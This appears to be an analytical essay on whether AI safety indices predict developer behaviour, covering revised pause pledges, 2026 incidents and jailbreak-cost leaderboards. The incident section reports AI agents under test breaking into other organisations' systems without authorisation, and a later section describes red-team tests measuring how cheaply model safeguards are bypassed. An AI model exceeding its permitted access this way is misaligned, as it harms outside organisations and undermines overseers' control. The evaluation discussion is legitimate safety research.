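Anthropic's change is the best documented. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, set capability levels and the safeguards each would require. PC Gamer quotes Anthropic's statement that the system implicitly required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, also say the old policy contained a commitment to pause. Anthropic replaced the policy on 24 February 2026.

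In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- The thresholds were more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing them did not show that the risk was high, and a long laboratory trial had also left the matter unclear.
- Governments had moved slowly, and politicians had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety.
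- One company might be unable to provide the safeguards that later levels would call for. The announcement cites a report by RAND, a research organisation, which describes the strongest standard of protection against theft as "currently not possible".

According to Firstpost, the company also told Business Insider that "heightened competition" had influenced the decision. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) extends this point, arguing that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. The world could then be less safe than if nobody had stopped.

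This argument is coherent, but it depends on the company being more careful than its rivals, which it is badly placed to judge. Every developer can make the same argument about the others. Reviewers for the AI Safety Index objected that when all developers excuse themselves this way, they encourage a race to the bottom. By the policy's own account, the situation it describes "has not yet arisen". The tests' ambiguity is a better reason to rewrite the thresholds than to give up the pause, since a company can decide in advance to treat an unclear result as a warning. Anthropic says it did this with its existing safeguards.

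The current policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a strong case that they have contained the catastrophic risks, but its own protections fall short of theirs. Anthropic also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases. Because Anthropic decides whether the evidence is clear or strong enough, an outsider could rarely be confident that the commitment applied.

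In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework to let it adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly admit any adjustment, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause. Forecasters can at least check for the promised public admission.

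A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute judged that Google DeepMind had in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had also retreated. The reviewers found companies across the industry reasoning that they need not apply their rules strictly when competitors do not apply similar ones.

A company breaks a promise if it doesn't do what it promised when the promise comes due. It revises a promise openly if it announces and explains the new terms beforehand. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that officially giving up a commitment shows more integrity than silently breaking it later. That is right about honesty, but anyone who expected a pause because of the old policy now has less reason to expect one. An index could therefore reasonably raise the developer's score for candour even though a pause has become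 less likely.

Timing also matters, because a company can avoid ever breaking a promise by revising each one shortly before it becomes hard to keep. Anthropic's published list of changes shows nine versions of the policy by July 2026, five of them from that year. In March 2025 the company dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models that needed the level below. In May 2025 it removed sophisticated insiders from the threats covered by its security standard for more capable models, and in the same month it first put the safeguards for that level into use. It argued that such insiders mattered little to the risks in question, which may be true, but it still matters for forecasting that the requirement became easier to meet just as it began to apply.

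The chance that a company does what it promised is

s × k + (1 − s) × d,

where s is the chance that the promise is still in force when its condition arises, k is the chance that the company then keeps it, and d is the chance that the company would do the same thing without a promise. If s is 40 per cent, k is 80 and d is 20, the result is 0.32 + 0.12, or 44 per cent. Someone who forgot that companies revise their promises would have said 80. For pauses, s deserves particular attention, since only five of the nine developers in the index had published safety frameworks, and four of those five had weakened their pledges.

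A promise that a company keeps even when doing so hurts its business is much better evidence. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract after refusing to allow unrestricted use of its model, over concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. However, Anthropic was one of four developers that gradually reversed earlier bans on military work between 2024 and 2026. When interviewers asked its chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the company's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he said he did not know how the military had used the system, but that the use did not violate the company's limits. Even a developer that refuses some contracts may be unable to verify how its customers use its models.

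The institute concludes that stated commitments are an "unreliable proxy" for safety practice at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, but its own index gives credit for signing several voluntary agreements. The institute also describes newer statements in which Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind said they would support a slowdown or pause. In all of these statements, support depends on rival companies in several countries stopping at the same time, and none defines what would start or end a pause. A forecaster can give such statements almost no weight until someone specifies a condition that outsiders could check.

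### The incidents of 2026

A safety score ought to help predict incidents such as a developer's models entering other organisations' computer systems without authorisation. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta each acknowledged such incidents, in disclosures that began soon after the Future of Life Institute finished collecting evidence for the July 2026 edition of its index.

Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents (models that carry out a series of actions on their own) that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to the technical report it published in August.

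On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. Anadolu Agency reported that these tests dated back to April, so the public learned of the earliest at least three months later. Reuters reported a fourth disclosure from the company in September. Google and Meta have made similar acknowledgements.

The four developers that had incidents were the four highest-ranked in the July edition. If incidents had affected four of the nine developers at random, the chance that those four would be the top four would be 1 in 126. Coincidence is therefore a poor explanation, but the pattern doesn't show that high-scoring developers are more careless.

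The leading developers run more agents and more tests, so they have more opportunities for an accident. The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic both happened during testing. Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral, which all had an F for risk assessment in July, had shown reviewers little evidence of such testing. A company that hardly tests its models for dangerous abilities will rarely have an accident during testing, but it may not discover those abilities until the public is using the model.

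Better monitoring has a similar effect. OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to connect it with its own agents, and a developer with poorer records might never have made the connection. The high scorers may also be more willing to disclose what they find, partly because the index rewards disclosure through an indicator on how companies report serious incidents. But OpenAI's acknowledgement is weak evidence of candour, because Hugging Face had already made the attack public.

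The disclosures also don't establish that high scorers are the most open, so they shouldn't be counted as a success for the index. The sample is only nine companies, and their acknowledgements may not be independent, since one company's disclosure gives the others a reason to search their own records. The match with the ranking also depends on the edition. In the December 2025 edition, Meta ranked sixth of eight, so the four companies would have ranked first, second, third and sixth.

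The invented example below shows how disclosure can reverse a comparison.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an incident in a year | 20% | 40% |
| Chance that an incident becomes public | 90% | 30% |
| Chance of a publicly known incident | 18% | 12% |
| Chance of a hidden incident if none becomes public | 2% | 32% |

B is twice as likely to have an incident, but A is more likely to have one reported in the news. The last row uses the same method for a clean year as for a clean record on retaliation. It divides the chance of a hidden incident by the chance of a year with no incident in the news, which gives 0.02 / 0.82, or about 2%, for A and 0.28 / 0.88, or about 32%, for B. An outsider who sees no incident at either company should be fairly confident that A had none but still quite worried that B did.

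To correct for this, a forecaster needs to know the share of incidents that each developer discloses. Victims' reports can help to estimate it. If victims independently report ten break-ins by a developer's models, and the developer had already reported six of them, a rough estimate of its disclosure rate is 60 per cent. This estimate will be too high if the incidents that victims notice are also the easiest for the developer to notice. There are currently too few cases to estimate the rate this way for any AI company.

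The reviewers anticipated these events better in their written comments than in their grades. In July they warned that companies were paying too little attention to risks from models in internal use, and advised OpenAI to assess those risks before using a model widely inside the company rather than afterwards. Unlike OpenAI's C grade, these comments would have given a forecaster a reason to expect trouble before a public release. But the reviewers made dozens of criticisms, so some were likely to look prescient whatever happened next.

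### What a proper test would need

There appears to be no published test of whether the AI Safety Index, SaferAI's ratings or the Foundation Model Transparency Index predicts what developers later do. Wang and colleagues describe a 2024 study of the usefulness of an older index, the Corporate Accountability Index, which scores technology and telecommunications companies on how far they respect users' rights. For that study, Kogen read internal documents and interviewed people at 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, and found that the index gave social movements clear and newsworthy information. An index can help campaigners in this way without predicting what companies will do.

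A proper test would record the scores first and then count later events. Evidence of those events should come from sources that weren't used for the scores, because otherwise a company that publishes a lot could get both a high score and a good record from the same documents. A test that counts incidents would also have to allow for differences in exposure and disclosure.

The main obstacle to testing whether scores predict incidents is the small number of companies. Suppose that high scorers have an incident in 20 per cent of years and low scorers in 40 per cent, and that every incident becomes public. A researcher would need about 80 company-years of data in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. With nine developers, collecting that much data would take about 18 years, and the companies and their technology would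 have changed greatly by then.

Researchers could learn faster whether scores predict behavior by studying frequent events, such as whether a developer publishes a model card on the day of a release, answers a report of a security flaw by its own deadline, or gives outside testers the access it promised. Each developer would supply many cases a year, though cases from the same company are not fully independent. These events are less important than a break-in, but a score that fails to predict them would be hard to trust for rarer events.

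An index may also make its own predictions wrong by changing what companies do. If a low grade leads a developer to improve its monitoring, the grade will look like a bad forecast even though it did some good. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, claims in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that the institute's survey is already affecting companies' internal discussions. He points out that more than half of the companies now answer the survey, which shows that they care about their scores but not that they have changed their practices.

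### How to use a score in a forecast

A forecaster who wants to use a score now should begin with an event that somebody could check, such as "During 2027, developer X will publicly acknowledge that one of its models entered another organisation's systems without authorisation." This forecast specifies a company, a period and an observable act, whereas people will disagree about whether "Developer X will behave responsibly" came true. Because the event is a public acknowledgement, the forecaster does not have to guess how many incidents stay hidden.

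The next step is to find a base rate, which is how often such events have happened at similar companies. Four of nine developers (44 per cent) made such an acknowledgement in 2026. With so few cases, a standard 95 per cent interval runs from about 19 to 73 per cent. The true range is wider still, because the four cases may be connected and developers have presumably changed their testing since.

The forecaster then adjusts for exposure. If p is the base rate and m is how much relevant activity the developer has compared with the average, a simple adjustment is

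1 − (1 − p)^m.

For a developer that runs half as many agents and tests as average, this gives 1 − (1 − 0.44)^0.5, or about 25 per cent. The formula treats every test as equally risky, which is crude, but ignoring exposure would be worse. Outsiders rarely know how many tests a company runs, so they may have to estimate m from its size and the number of models it releases.

The forecaster uses the score only at this point, turning the probability into odds and multiplying them by a likelihood ratio. This ratio is how common such a score is among developers that have the event, divided by how common it is among those that do not. A probability of 25 per cent means odds of 1 to 3. The table shows how different likelihood ratios would change that probability.

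| Likelihood ratio | New probability |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14% |
| 0.9 | 23% |
| 1 | 25% |
| 1.1 | 27% |
| 2 | 40% |

It is unclear whether a developer's high score should put the ratio above or below 1. Good safety practice should make an incident less likely, but good monitoring and openness make the developer more likely to acknowledge one. The events of 2026 suggest that the second effect may be stronger. Until better data exist, the ratio should stay between about 0.9 and 1.1, so the score should hardly change the forecast.

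Past data could justify a larger adjustment. In a hypothetical example, 30 promises by AI developers have come due since an index scored the companies. High scorers made 12 of the 20 kept promises (60 per cent) and three of the ten broken ones (30 per cent), so a high score has a likelihood ratio of 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5 for a broken promise. The 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.2 to 1.4, which includes 1, so a cautious forecaster might use 0.7 and wait for more cases.

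A developer's record on a given kind of promise is often a better guide than its overall score to whether it will keep the next one. Suppose other companies published model cards on time for seven of ten recent releases, while the developer missed both of its own deadlines. Pooling all twelve releases gives a probability of 7/12, or 58 per cent, that its next model card will be on time. Someone who believes that companies differ a lot should give more weight to the developer's own two failures and choose a lower figure. The overall score adds little here because it also covers watermarks, legal structure and much else unrelated to meeting deadlines.

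Forecasters can test whether a score helps by making each forecast twice, with and without the score, and comparing the errors once the outcome is known. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Suppose the score moves a forecast from 25 to 14 per cent. The error falls from 0.06 to 0.02 if the event does not happen, but rises from 0.56 to 0.74 if it does. A forecaster who relies too much on a score can therefore do slightly better for years and then lose the whole advantage when one serious incident occurs.

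### Testing the models instead

Some organisations test the models instead of using company documents. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) ranks models by how hard it is to get past their safeguards against misuse for chemical, biological and cyber attacks. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in California, tested one model from each of four developers under identical conditions. It estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a reusable method that worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one of these areas. The table shows the results from 29 July beside the AI Safety Index scores from the same month.

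| Developer and model | Estimated cost | AI Safety Index |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 | None found; over $14,000 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; over $14,000 | 2.28 |
| Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 | 2.01 |
| xAI, Grok 4.5 | $58 | 0.65 |

The order is the same, apart from the tie at the top. A random ranking of four companies would fit these results one time in 12, so the match is mildly encouraging for the index. The index's evidence stopped on 3 June, so this comparison is closer to a real prediction than the one with the White House commitments. But the index already includes several safety benchmarks, which makes some agreement likely, and four models is a very small sample.

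The gaps between developers' scores are less encouraging. The AI Safety Index places Google DeepMind close behind OpenAI and far ahead of xAI, but in FAR.AI's tests, Google's model is much closer to xAI's than to OpenAI's. SaferAI's ratings of safety frameworks also put Google DeepMind closer to xAI. Google DeepMind's place in the Index's top group would have misled anyone trying to judge whether Google's safeguards would withstand misuse.

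FAR.AI warns that a model that withstands its tests may still be insecure. It used a representative set of attacks and assumed an attacker who makes little effort, while a skilled one could find many more weaknesses. The dollar figures measure how hard an attack method is to find with FAR.AI's own tools and are not market prices. FAR.AI also found that every weakness belonged to a known class with existing defences, so a low result suggests that a developer had not used protections that its competitors had.

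Two more measures of this kind appeared in December 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, so a model can't get a perfect score by refusing everything. The index combines four public evaluations with a new one that checks whether refusals hold up when users try common tricks. The security company Gray Swan launched a tracker of how models behave when they act as agents. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports large differences between models, with open ones doing worst.

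Testing a model directly removes the developer's control over the evidence, but the tester may still not be independent. According to Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*, Gray Swan provides security services to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and its co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. These connections do not make Gray Swan's results wrong, but the results would be more credible if testers without such customers reached similar ones.

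Test results are also narrower than the indices, since they show only how a particular model responded at a particular time. A developer can build strong filters while ignoring its own researchers' warnings about the next model. A recent test deserves much more weight than an index of policies in a forecast about misuse of an existing model, but it is only indirect evidence about whether managers will delay a launch. Past delays and promises kept at a sacrifice are more relevant to that forecast.
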